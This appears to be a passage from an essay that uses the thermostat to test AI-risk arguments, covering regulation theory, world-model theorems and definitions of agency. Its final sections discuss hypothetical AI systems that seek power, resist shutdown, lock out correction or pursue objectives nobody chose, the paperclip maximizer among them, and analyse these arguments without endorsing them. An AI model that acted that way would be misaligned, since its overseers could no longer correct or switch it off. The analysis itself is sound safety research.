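Battle's experiment shows that a physical robot can find such an orbit by blind search, but he gives no success rate or average search time. He also made the search much easier. He fixed most connections in advance, leaving the program only four numbers to vary. If the robot strayed too far from the lamp, a separate routine brought it back to a set distance and direction before the next attempt. If it hit the lamp, another routine made it reverse for a second. Battle had to foresee these failures himself,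 and his routines limited the damage from bad trials.

### The law of requisite variety

In his second book, Ashby worked out a limit that applies to every kind of regulator, whether it searches blindly, plans or follows a fixed rule. He called the number of distinct possibilities in a set its "variety". A regulator's job is to stop the variety in disturbances from reaching the thing it protects. If someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell from the temperature that it is getting hot outside, the air conditioner isn't working well.

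Ashby presents regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. Suppose a cold evening can cool a room by 1 to 8 °C, in whole degrees, and the regulator can either leave a heater off or run it all evening, which adds 4 °C. The table then gives the change in room temperature by the end of the evening.

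| Cooling due to the weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −1 | +3 |
| 2 °C | −2 | +2 |
| 3 °C | −3 | +1 |
| 4 °C | −4 | 0 |
| 5 °C | −5 | −1 |
| 6 °C | −6 | −2 |
| 7 °C | −7 | −3 |
| 8 °C | −8 | −4 |

If the heater stays off for the four milder evenings and on for the four colder ones, the eight disturbances lead to only four outcomes, from −1 to −4. No policy can produce fewer than four, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the two columns and so can result from at most two of the eight disturbances.

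In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, 3 bits of variety in the disturbances minus 1 bit in the responses leaves at least 2 bits, or four possible outcomes. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator that has reached this minimum can reduce the variety of outcomes further only by increasing the variety of its responses.

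The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Many real systems violate this assumption. If up to k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under the same response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). In a room so well insulated that neighbouring rows of the table merged in pairs, two responses might be enough to leave only two outcomes. Ashby's example of such passive protection is the tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing before the animal has to act.

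The law follows from counting the entries in a table, so Ashby could say that it does not depend on experiment and that no new device will overturn it. Measurement is still needed to determine whether a particular table describes a particular room.

The law also concerns only the number of outcomes. Ashby treats their closeness to the desired value as a separate requirement. In the example, someone who wanted the smallest change each evening would turn the heater on at 3 °C of cooling instead of 5 °C and get six different outcomes.

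### Why designers add abilities

A thermostat with two switch positions can hold a room close to 20 °C in many kinds of weather because it can switch many times in an evening, so its response is a pattern of heating over time. An hour divided into ten-minute slots allows 64 on-off patterns, which deliver seven different amounts of heat. The job is also easier because the room doesn't need to be at exactly 20 °C, and any temperature from 19.5 to 20.5 °C can count as the same outcome.

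But none of those patterns will cool the room in a heatwave or warm it when the boiler has broken. The law sets a minimum number of responses, but those responses must also work against the disturbance. A regulator with few abilities can hold its condition against only a few kinds of disturbance, however well it uses those abilities. Drawing on studies that included a simulated homeostat, Williams (2006) similarly concluded in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* that a system's ability to adapt to a disturbance depends on the variety of responses it can produce.

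A vaccine refrigerator that can only switch its compressor on and off can cope with warm days and an open door. Its owner has to add a battery or a generator in case the power fails, and a second compressor or a way to call an engineer in case the compressor breaks. Each addition widens the action space. The refrigerator may also need new sensors, because a controller with eight responses can't match them to eight faults if its only reading is a temperature that rises the same way for all of them. In Ashby's terms, a regulator can't block more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. He and Roger Conant later proved a theorem about how far good regulation also requires a model of the system.

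With ten added devices, each either on or off, the refrigerator has 1,024 possible combinations. A homeostat could search through them, but the vaccines might spoil long before it found one that worked. An engineer can avoid the search by writing a rule that pairs each fault with a remedy, as long as someone has anticipated the fault. A controller that can predict the effect of each combination might handle unanticipated faults, but it needs a world model.

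The law concerns the number of available responses, whichever device makes them. A generator with its own voltage sensor can start when the mains supply fails without being connected to the thermostat, so an owner can add protection without giving any one controller wide powers. Separate devices work well as long as they don't disturb one another. If a heater is set to 22 °C and an air conditioner in the same room to 20 °C, each on its own thermostat, both can run all day, one heating the room while the other cools it. To stop this, either a person has to notice or a single controller has to manage both devices.

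## Whether regulation requires a model of the world

Neither the thermostat nor the homeostat appears to have a world model, but a well-known theorem seems to imply that they must. In the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that regulation requires making a model, and they inferred that the brain must model its surroundings. If that were true of every good regulator, a thermostat would have a model of its room, and one of the main differences between it and a dangerous planner would disappear. The idea remains influential, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect room thermostats with the world models of AI systems.

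### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns the same kind of game as Ashby's table of cold evenings. Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by entropy, which describes how widely the outcomes are spread. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 2 bits for four. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible.

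Suppose the eight evenings in the table are equally likely. The heater adds 4 °C. If the regulator turns it on only on the four colder evenings, there are four equally likely outcomes, which gives an entropy of 2 bits, the minimum. Now suppose the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heater whenever the weather cools the room by 5 °C. Half of those evenings end 1 °C down and half end 5 °C down. If the regulator always turned the heater on, they would all end 1 °C down, as the mildest evenings already do, and the outcomes would be less spread out.

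Conant and Ashby prove this in general. If an optimal regulator sometimes responds differently to the same event, those responses must all lead to the same outcome, since otherwise it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by using one of them more often. It would therefore regulate just as well under a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby count a regulator that follows such a rule as a model of the system.

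This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator could copy its input and still count as a model, however complicated the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator could also count as one if it gave the same response to every event. In the example, the "model" is a list that pairs each of eight kinds of evening with one of two switch positions. Nothing in the list represents the fact that the heater adds 4 °C.

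The theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title suggests. It applies only to optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth notes that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

Low entropy isn't the same as good regulation, either. The policy that keeps the room closest to its original temperature turns the heater on when the cooling is 3 °C or more. It reduces the average change from 2.5 °C to 1.75 °C but raises the entropy from 2 bits to 2.5, so it is worse by Conant and Ashby's measure. A room that always cooled to 5 °C would have zero entropy, the best possible score.

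Conant and Ashby also had mainly in mind a different kind of regulator from the thermostat. A thermostat is error-controlled, so it responds only after the temperature has changed. They contrast this with a cow in a stream of icy air, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and generates heat before the blood cools. They call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error must occur first, and say that they will concentrate on the other kind. They think the theorem extends to error control, with a weaker relation between regulator and system. But an on-off thermostat doesn't satisfy even this weaker relation if the "event" is the current temperature, because at 20 °C its heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

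### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The classical version applies to linear systems whose properties don't change over time, and it assumes that the controller still works when the system differs slightly from its description.

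Integral control is the simplest example. A constant outdoor temperature comes from a very simple process, a number that stays the same. The controller's running total of past errors behaves in the same way, since it stops changing once the error is zero. In the room used earlier, the total settles at

S = (20 − T_out)/6,

which is 2.5 when it is 5 °C outside and 3.3 when it is freezing. The controller has no outdoor sensor, yet someone who knew the room well could work out the outdoor temperature from this one stored number.

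The number is ambiguous, though, because it depends only on how much heat the room needs. If a draught doubled the heat loss on a 12.5 °C day, the total would also settle at 2.5.

Integral control can't cancel every disturbance. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between 0 and 10 °C each day. The running total then lags behind the weather, and the room drifts about 0.2 °C to either side of 20 °C. To remove this error completely, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

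A copy of the weather's pattern doesn't predict the effects of the controller's actions, so it isn't a world model in the relevant sense. An integral controller can't use its running total to work out how cold the room would get if the heater stayed off. The principle requires a copy of whatever causes the disturbances, but Ruffini notes that it doesn't require a model of the room and heater beyond what the designer needs to make the loop stable.

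Even this limited kind of model follows only under strong conditions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind one general version of the principle:

1. The source of the disturbances runs by itself, and the controller can't affect it.
2. The controller succeeds, so from any starting point the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
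3. Once there, the controller no longer depends on what it senses.
4. Each state of the disturbance source then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. They also call the third assumption strong, because it fails for a controller that must keep responding to noise to stay within a margin of error. An on-off thermostat violates it even without noise, because it keeps the room between two temperature limits by switching on or off each time the room reaches one of them. Ruffini also notes that such a thermostat lacks the required internal model and never settles exactly at its set point.

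Ruffini proposes a broader test, in which a regulator succeeds if the record of temperatures is easier to compress with the regulator on than off. The bigger the improvement, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share a substantial amount of information. Ruffini counts this shared information as a model, and so credits even an on-off thermostat with a highly compressed model that covers facts such as that heating warms the room. But shared information doesn't imply an ability to predict, since a key shares information with the lock it fits and can't predict anything.

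### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, provided that time passes in steps and nothing happens at random. In this theorem, an outside observer attributes the model to the regulator, much as people treat a chess program as if it had beliefs and goals, so the model is not a property of the regulator alone.

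In their setting, the regulator is in some state x and the environment in some state y. At each step the regulator takes an action that depends only on x. The environment changes in response and sends back a sensor reading, and the regulator moves to a new state that depends on x and the reading.

The observer first chooses a *good set*, G, which contains the combinations (x, y) that count as success. For a thermostat, Virgo and colleagues suggest every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. Being in the good set now doesn't guarantee staying there, because the next step may lead out of it. They therefore define a *regulating set*, R, as a set of combinations that

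- contains at least one combination,
- lies entirely inside G, and
- is *forward-closed*, meaning that every combination in it leads to another combination in it.

A system that starts in R stays in G for ever. The regulator is a good one if such a set exists.

The observer can now read beliefs off the regulating set. For each state of the regulator, the *belief map* is

ψ(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

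While the regulator is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x).

These sets count as beliefs only if they change sensibly as readings arrive. If someone knows that the environment is in one of several states, takes an action and then sees a reading, they can work out which states are now possible. They may forget some of what they have learnt, but they mustn't rule out a state that is still possible. Virgo and colleagues call a belief map consistent if the regulator's beliefs always follow this rule.

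The main lemma is that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed. If (x, y) is in R, the observer interprets the regulator as considering environment state y possible. Forward closure means that the next combination is also in R, so the regulator is interpreted as considering the next environment state possible too. Because R lies inside G, the regulator's goal is met in every state it is interpreted as considering possible. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment, updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met.

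Virgo and colleagues apply this to a doorstop. It has one state, no sensor and no choice of action, but it keeps a door open, so the theorem applies. Its single, unchanging "belief" is that the world is in one of the situations in which the door stays open, though the set of those situations may be very complicated. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue and who ends up knowing who committed the crime. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators must always begin by building a model.

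### What a thermostat believes

An on-off thermostat lies very close to the doorstop. Take the same room again, with 5 °C outside, thresholds of 19.5 and 20.5 °C and a reading every minute. The temperature changes by about 0.024 °C a minute near the thresholds, so it can pass one by that much before the thermostat reacts. One regulating set is:

| State of the thermostat | Room temperatures in the regulating set |
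|---|---|
| Heater on | 19.47 to 20.50 °C |
| Heater off | 19.50 to 20.53 °C |

Every combination in the table leads to another in the table, and all are between 19 and 25 °C. The two ranges are the thermostat's "beliefs", and they overlap almost completely, so learning that the heater is on rules out only the top 0.03 °C.

Suppose the heater is on and a reading of 20.51 °C arrives. A careful reasoner would now know the temperature, but the thermostat switches the heater off and its belief becomes "between 19.50 and 20.53 °C". That belief is consistent because the range includes 20.51 °C, though it omits nearly all the information in the reading.

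A different observer could choose the largest regulating set that fits between 19 and 25 °C. The thermostat would then believe that the temperature is in a range of approximately 19.00 to 24.98 °C when the heater is on and 19.03 to 25.00 °C when it is off. The device and its behaviour would be unchanged, but the ranges it believes in would be almost six times as wide.

The off switch appears in neither belief, because both observers described the environment only by its temperature. An observer could also include whether the power is on and whether someone is about to cut it. A long power cut would take the room below 19 °C, so the regulating set could contain only situations that don't lead to one. In both of its states, the thermostat would then "believe" with certainty that no long power cut was coming, and no reading could change this. On this interpretation, a thermostat doesn't represent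 shutdown as a threat.

The consistency rule also covers only the action the regulator takes in each state. While the heater is on, the thermostat's beliefs have to fit only what happens with the heater on. The observer's description of the room includes what would happen with it off, but nothing in the thermostat has to represent that. A regulator can therefore satisfy the theorem of Virgo and colleagues without any information it could use for lookahead.

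### When success does require a model

Wentworth's repair of the original theorem leads to a more substantial kind of model. A regulator receives data about a system and must store a summary of it before it receives one of many possible tasks. Suppose that any two sets of data with different implications for the system's state require different choices in at least one task. Then the smallest summary that allows the best choice in every task contains exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. A thermostat has just one kind of task and needs to store only the position of a switch.

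Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a related result for agents that can carry out many different instructions. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. An agent needs this kind of model for lookahead because it covers every action, including ones the agent doesn't take.

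A goal in this setting is a series of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 percent of the time.

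In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how often a boiler lights when the agent presses the ignition button. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of betting correctly, with its first action, on whether the boiler will light more than r times in the agent's next 100 presses. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" when r is high. If it switches at r = 70, the boiler must light 70 percent of the time, to within roughly one percentage point. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and result, and so recover the whole world model from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

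An imperfect agent may change over too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for any depth n greater than 1. The following values are for an event with a true probability of one half:

| Depth of goals | Maximum error, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
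| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it does so on goals a thousand steps deep.

The theorem requires this level of success on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a few of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke this requirement by failing completely at some goals. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

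Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, by contrast, don't need a world model, though they might still have one. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it can meet with its next action. They construct a single policy that is optimal for any transition probability from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore carry no information about the probability, and no method could recover a world model from them.

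The main theorem is weakest for rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 could be wrong about that chance by up to 1.5 percentage points. It could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This matters for threats to a maintenance goal, because many of them are unlikely on any given day. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent can't return from a permanent shutdown.

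### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that may choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent could toss a coin between the two bets and achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the boiler. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For an event with a probability of one half, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error is 0.12 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering only two alternative series of sub-goals, are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

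The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can meet the goals in the proof by wandering at random after its first action, so it only needs to judge which bet is more likely to succeed. It might succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

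A regulator's goal is often to control a sensor reading rather than the condition the sensor is meant to track. A refrigerator's thermostat keeps a temperature reading within limits, while the owner wants the vaccines inside to stay cold. Controlling the reading requires less knowledge of the world than keeping the vaccines cold, because it doesn't require knowing when the reading fails to reflect the vaccines' temperature.

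### Variety and depth

Keeping a room between 19 and 25 °C for the next thousand minutes is a very deep goal in Richens and colleagues' terms, since it consists of a thousand sub-goals in a row. A thermostat can achieve it almost every time in ordinary weather. It needs no world model to do so, because this is the only kind of goal it can pursue. Turning the dial changes the target temperature, but no setting makes the thermostat choose between two bets about the heater. It would also follow the same rule if the heater were twice as powerful, so nobody could infer the heater's power from the rule.

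An agent that is perfect at every one-step goal has the opposite limitation, great variety without depth, and doesn't need a world model either. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an agent needs one only if it succeeds at goals that are both varied and deep.

A maintenance goal has depth but no variety, so by itself it doesn't require a system to have a world model. The hospital's AI agent has more varied tasks if it must also find an engineer, order a spare compressor and move the vaccines to another building when both refrigerators fail. Real hospitals don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, but an agent that did all this reliably would probably need to predict the effects of many different actions. It would need the same knowledge if the hospital used it for deliveries instead of upkeep.

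All of these theorems concern information, not motives. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In their setting, the agent only has to be good at pursuing whichever goal it is given. If its model included the hospital's power switch, the same predictions would help it keep the power on or turn it off, depending on its goal.

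## Whether a thermostat is an agent with a goal

A world model can serve many different goals, so it matters what counts as having a goal. Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether feedback devices have goals or are agents, mainly because they apply different tests. Some tests are based only on behaviour, while others require a particular kind of process inside the device.

### Purpose as feedback

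Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tied purpose to feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on a wartime anti-aircraft device. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. They admit that this is vague, but they don't think it covers every machine. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final state, and reaching a goal isn't built into a gun, since a person can fire it at random. By contrast, a target-seeking torpedo's current error controls how it steers. This is negative feedback, which they think all purposeful behaviour may require.

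"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't mention thermostats, but a thermostat with its heater easily passes its test for purpose. The paper divides feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows a source without extrapolating its path, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. A thermostat belongs with the amoeba because it has a purpose in this sense but doesn't need to predict anything to achieve it.

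### Beliefs and the intentional stance

John McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, a simple thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

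When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. Talking this way helped to separate a wrong reading from a failed action. But McCarthy concedes that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and he thinks such talk is most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

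The philosopher John Searle scornfully calls McCarthy's view his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). The two disagree partly about what a belief is. McCarthy's criterion concerns what people learn about a machine from a description of it, so a machine could meet it without understanding anything.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns such descriptions into a general method of prediction, the intentional stance. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the predictor uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which the predictor assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. Most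 people take the design stance towards an alarm clock, so they can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The belief maps of Virgo and colleagues, in which an observer attributes beliefs to a regulator, are a related mathematical idea.

The intentional stance can be applied to anything, so Dennett needs a reason to exclude the silly cases. He imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already. With people, and often with chess computers, the stance gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by any other method.

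Dennett calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case. Someone with little mechanical knowledge may find it useful to think that the thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer doesn't need to think this way, because the mechanism is easy to understand in full. The belief may not even be about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and output.

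*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends intentional explanations on the grounds that they can reveal patterns a chemical explanation would miss. Its example is animals looking for food, but the point also applies, more weakly, to thermostats. A bent metal strip and a number in a microchip have little in common physically, yet an intentional explanation can describe both as the belief that the room is too cold. But "the reading is below the lower threshold" groups them just as well without mentioning beliefs.

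Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating a building, and its internal states become more definitely about heat and about a particular room. He finds no "magic moment" at which a thermostat starts to really represent the world. His additions also let the thermostat do more, since one that buys fuel needs access to money.

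The stance works better for some systems than for others, so researchers have tried to measure how well it fits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that calculates the probability that a system is well described as an "agent" rather than a "device". They tested it only in small simulated grids.

### An agent without a goal

In the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The simplest kind, the simple reflex agent, follows rules of the form "if the reading is this, do that". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which defends a more demanding view of agency, gives the thermostat as a standard example of how broad the textbook's notion is.

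Russell and Norvig's more advanced agents keep track of parts of the world they can't currently sense, or use a goal to choose between actions. A thermostat does neither. It is therefore an agent on their definition, but not a goal-based one, because nothing inside it works out which action would lead to 20 °C. (Strictly, only a proportional thermostat is a pure reflex agent, because an on-off one has its one bit of memory.)

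Some recent definitions of an agent exclude thermostats. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to pursue its objectives through planning over several steps, which rules out purely reactive systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" because it keeps to its set point but uses that set point only to compare with the current temperature.

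### Search, control and return to a target

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often ask whether something is an "optimiser". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues reserve the word for systems that search internally among options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective stored in the system. They worry that training might produce a neural network that runs such a search with an objective its programmers never chose.

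On this definition, behaviour can't show whether a device is an agent with a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. An observer could always describe the cap as perfectly achieving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which would be uninformative. Like the cap, the thermostat fails the test because an engineer compared the possible designs, and the finished device only checks a temperature against a threshold.

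Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thinks this definition leaves out too much, and distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A selection process, such as a program that searches for good neural network settings, can try many candidates and get a score for each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets only one path through the world, so every action counts, and each can change which actions are possible later. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, and a thermostat is a simpler one. A chess program does both, because it compares many possible moves internally but can play each real game only once. The homeostat is harder to classify, because its blind search tries each arrangement in the real world.

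One of Hubinger's co-authors replied to Demski that they had focused on search because, when the situation changes, a searching system should still pick something that scores well, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, but it fits the thermostat. If someone moved the sensor from the room used earlier to the garden on a 5 °C day, the heater would never switch off, and the room would climb towards 35 °C.

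*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour, without reference to what happens inside it. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever is changing, so here it consists of the thermostat, the heater and the room. On a 5 °C day, the room gets back between its thresholds in about four hours and 47 minutes, whether it starts at 10 °C or at 30 °C.

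The definition is easy to satisfy, though. A room with no thermostat or heater drifts to 5 °C from any starting temperature, so it also moves to a small target set. Flint accepts a similar case, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", because most people care about optimisation for being surprising or impressive in some way. Flint can still distinguish the heated room from the unheated one by how many kinds of disturbance each withstands. If the weather changes, the unheated room settles at a new temperature, while the heated one keeps returning to about 20 °C.

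Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target without harming its ability to reach targets. Turning the dial is enough for a thermostat. To give a tree a new target, such as leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genetic code in all its cells at once. By this measure the thermostat looks more like a machine with a goal than the tree does, but being easy to retarget also makes the thermostat easy to correct.

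### Five cases compared

Demski compares a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program. Applying the other definitions to the same five cases gives these results:

| Test | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Plant | Guided missile | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback guide it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with prediction | Yes, with prediction |
| Does the intentional stance help? | No | Barely | Somewhat | Somewhat | Greatly |
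| What type of agent is it? | None | Simple reflex | Reflex | Model-based | Goal-based |
| Does it search internally? | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Is it selection or control? | Neither | Control | Control | Control | Control, with selection inside |
| Does it return to a target after a disturbance? | No | Yes, with heater and room | Yes | Yes, within its range | Yes, against weaker players |

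The bottle cap fails every test and the chess program passes them all, but whether the other three pass depends on the definition. A plant can achieve complicated results even though no one could point to a goal inside it. Dennett notes that growers in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, which is useful advice even though the tree concludes nothing.

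The missile may track where its target is and steer by a formula, without comparing possible routes. It then has a simple world model and an explicit objective, but it isn't an optimiser by Hubinger's definition because it doesn't search. Demski thinks that some systems already seem like agents even though they don't search.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can settle cases like the thermostat without further choices by the observer. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The observer must choose a standard for judging each condition. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule that links readings to outputs. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to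 20 °C can have the "goal" of doing so, unless the observer adopts a principle that excludes trivial goals.

Whether a system seems like an agent depends as much on what its boundary includes as on the rule it follows. Suppose a visitor to a website typed in the temperature, the set point and whether the heater was on, and the page applied the thermostat's rule and displayed "on" or "off". The website would perform the same computation as the thermostat, but few people would call it an agent, because it has no sensor and no heater. A route planner on a phone searches through possible routes, which a thermostat never does, yet it seems less like an agent than a thermostat does because it only displays directions.

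### What the safety question depends on

Calling something an agent doesn't show that it is dangerous. *grokking the intentional stance* accepts that the intentional stance alone can't make the case for AI risk, and that the case must also explain why a system's mechanism would keep it behaving like an agent in unfamiliar situations. For a system with a maintenance goal, dangerous agency also requires that the system model shutdown or correction as a threat to that goal, and choose an action because it predicts the action would prevent it.

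A thermostat's wiring or program contains none of these features, and someone can check this without first deciding whether the thermostat is an agent. Even McCarthy, who readily ascribes beliefs to machines, gives it only three, and none is about its owner or its off switch. Rosenblueth and colleagues' machines can be purposeful without making predictions, and Russell and Norvig's reflex agents have no goal against which to judge an action. On Flint's account, the heated room recovers from an open window but not from someone unplugging the thermostat. A system that did recover whenever people switched it off would be worrying whatever was happening inside it.

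The absence of internal search is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe behaviour that worries them. Demski thinks a controller without search could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to turn on people. An engineer could build a thermostat that, unlike an ordinary one, locked its own cover whenever a hand came near. It would obstruct correction without predicting anything, but the engineer would have chosen that behaviour.

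## What the thermostat disproves and what it leaves standing

All four premises of the argument from upkeep to danger are true of a thermostat. Its owner wants the room kept at 20 °C indefinitely, many events could end that, and power would help prevent them. For example, a thermostat with a locked cover and control of its owner's bank account could keep the heating on through many mishaps. Yet thermostats don't seek power or resist being switched off.

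The argument fails at its last step, which requires the device to compare ways to keep the room warm for longer and choose one by its expected result. A thermostat doesn't do this because its rule doesn't represent how long the room will stay warm.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* explains this comparison using the "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Anyone who infers that this AI would improve its own intelligence is assuming that it can forecast what will happen if it does and if it doesn't, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, and that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips and takes the action it predicts will lead to more. To make a similar comparison, a thermostat would have to forecast how many winters the room would stay warm with its cover locked and with it unlocked. It makes neither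 forecast, so it has no outcomes to rank.

A thermostat doesn't learn from its results either. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a thermometer stuck at 67 °F in a house where the heater is set to come on below 70 °F. The thermostat keeps running the heater however hot the house gets, and never reacts to the reading staying the same.

### The exact result

A thermostat has a maintenance goal and doesn't seek power, so it disproves the claim that every system with such a goal seeks power. It is not evidence against the claim that capable planners with maintenance goals tend to seek power, because a thermostat isn't a planner, and observing more thermostats wouldn't change that. The claim about planners also describes a tendency, so even a planner that never sought power wouldn't refute it.

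| Claim | Verdict from the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Every system with a maintenance goal seeks power | False |
| A task with no end is enough to make a system resist shutdown | False |
| Keeping a condition true for years always requires planning | False |
| Capable planners with maintenance goals tend to seek power | Untouched |
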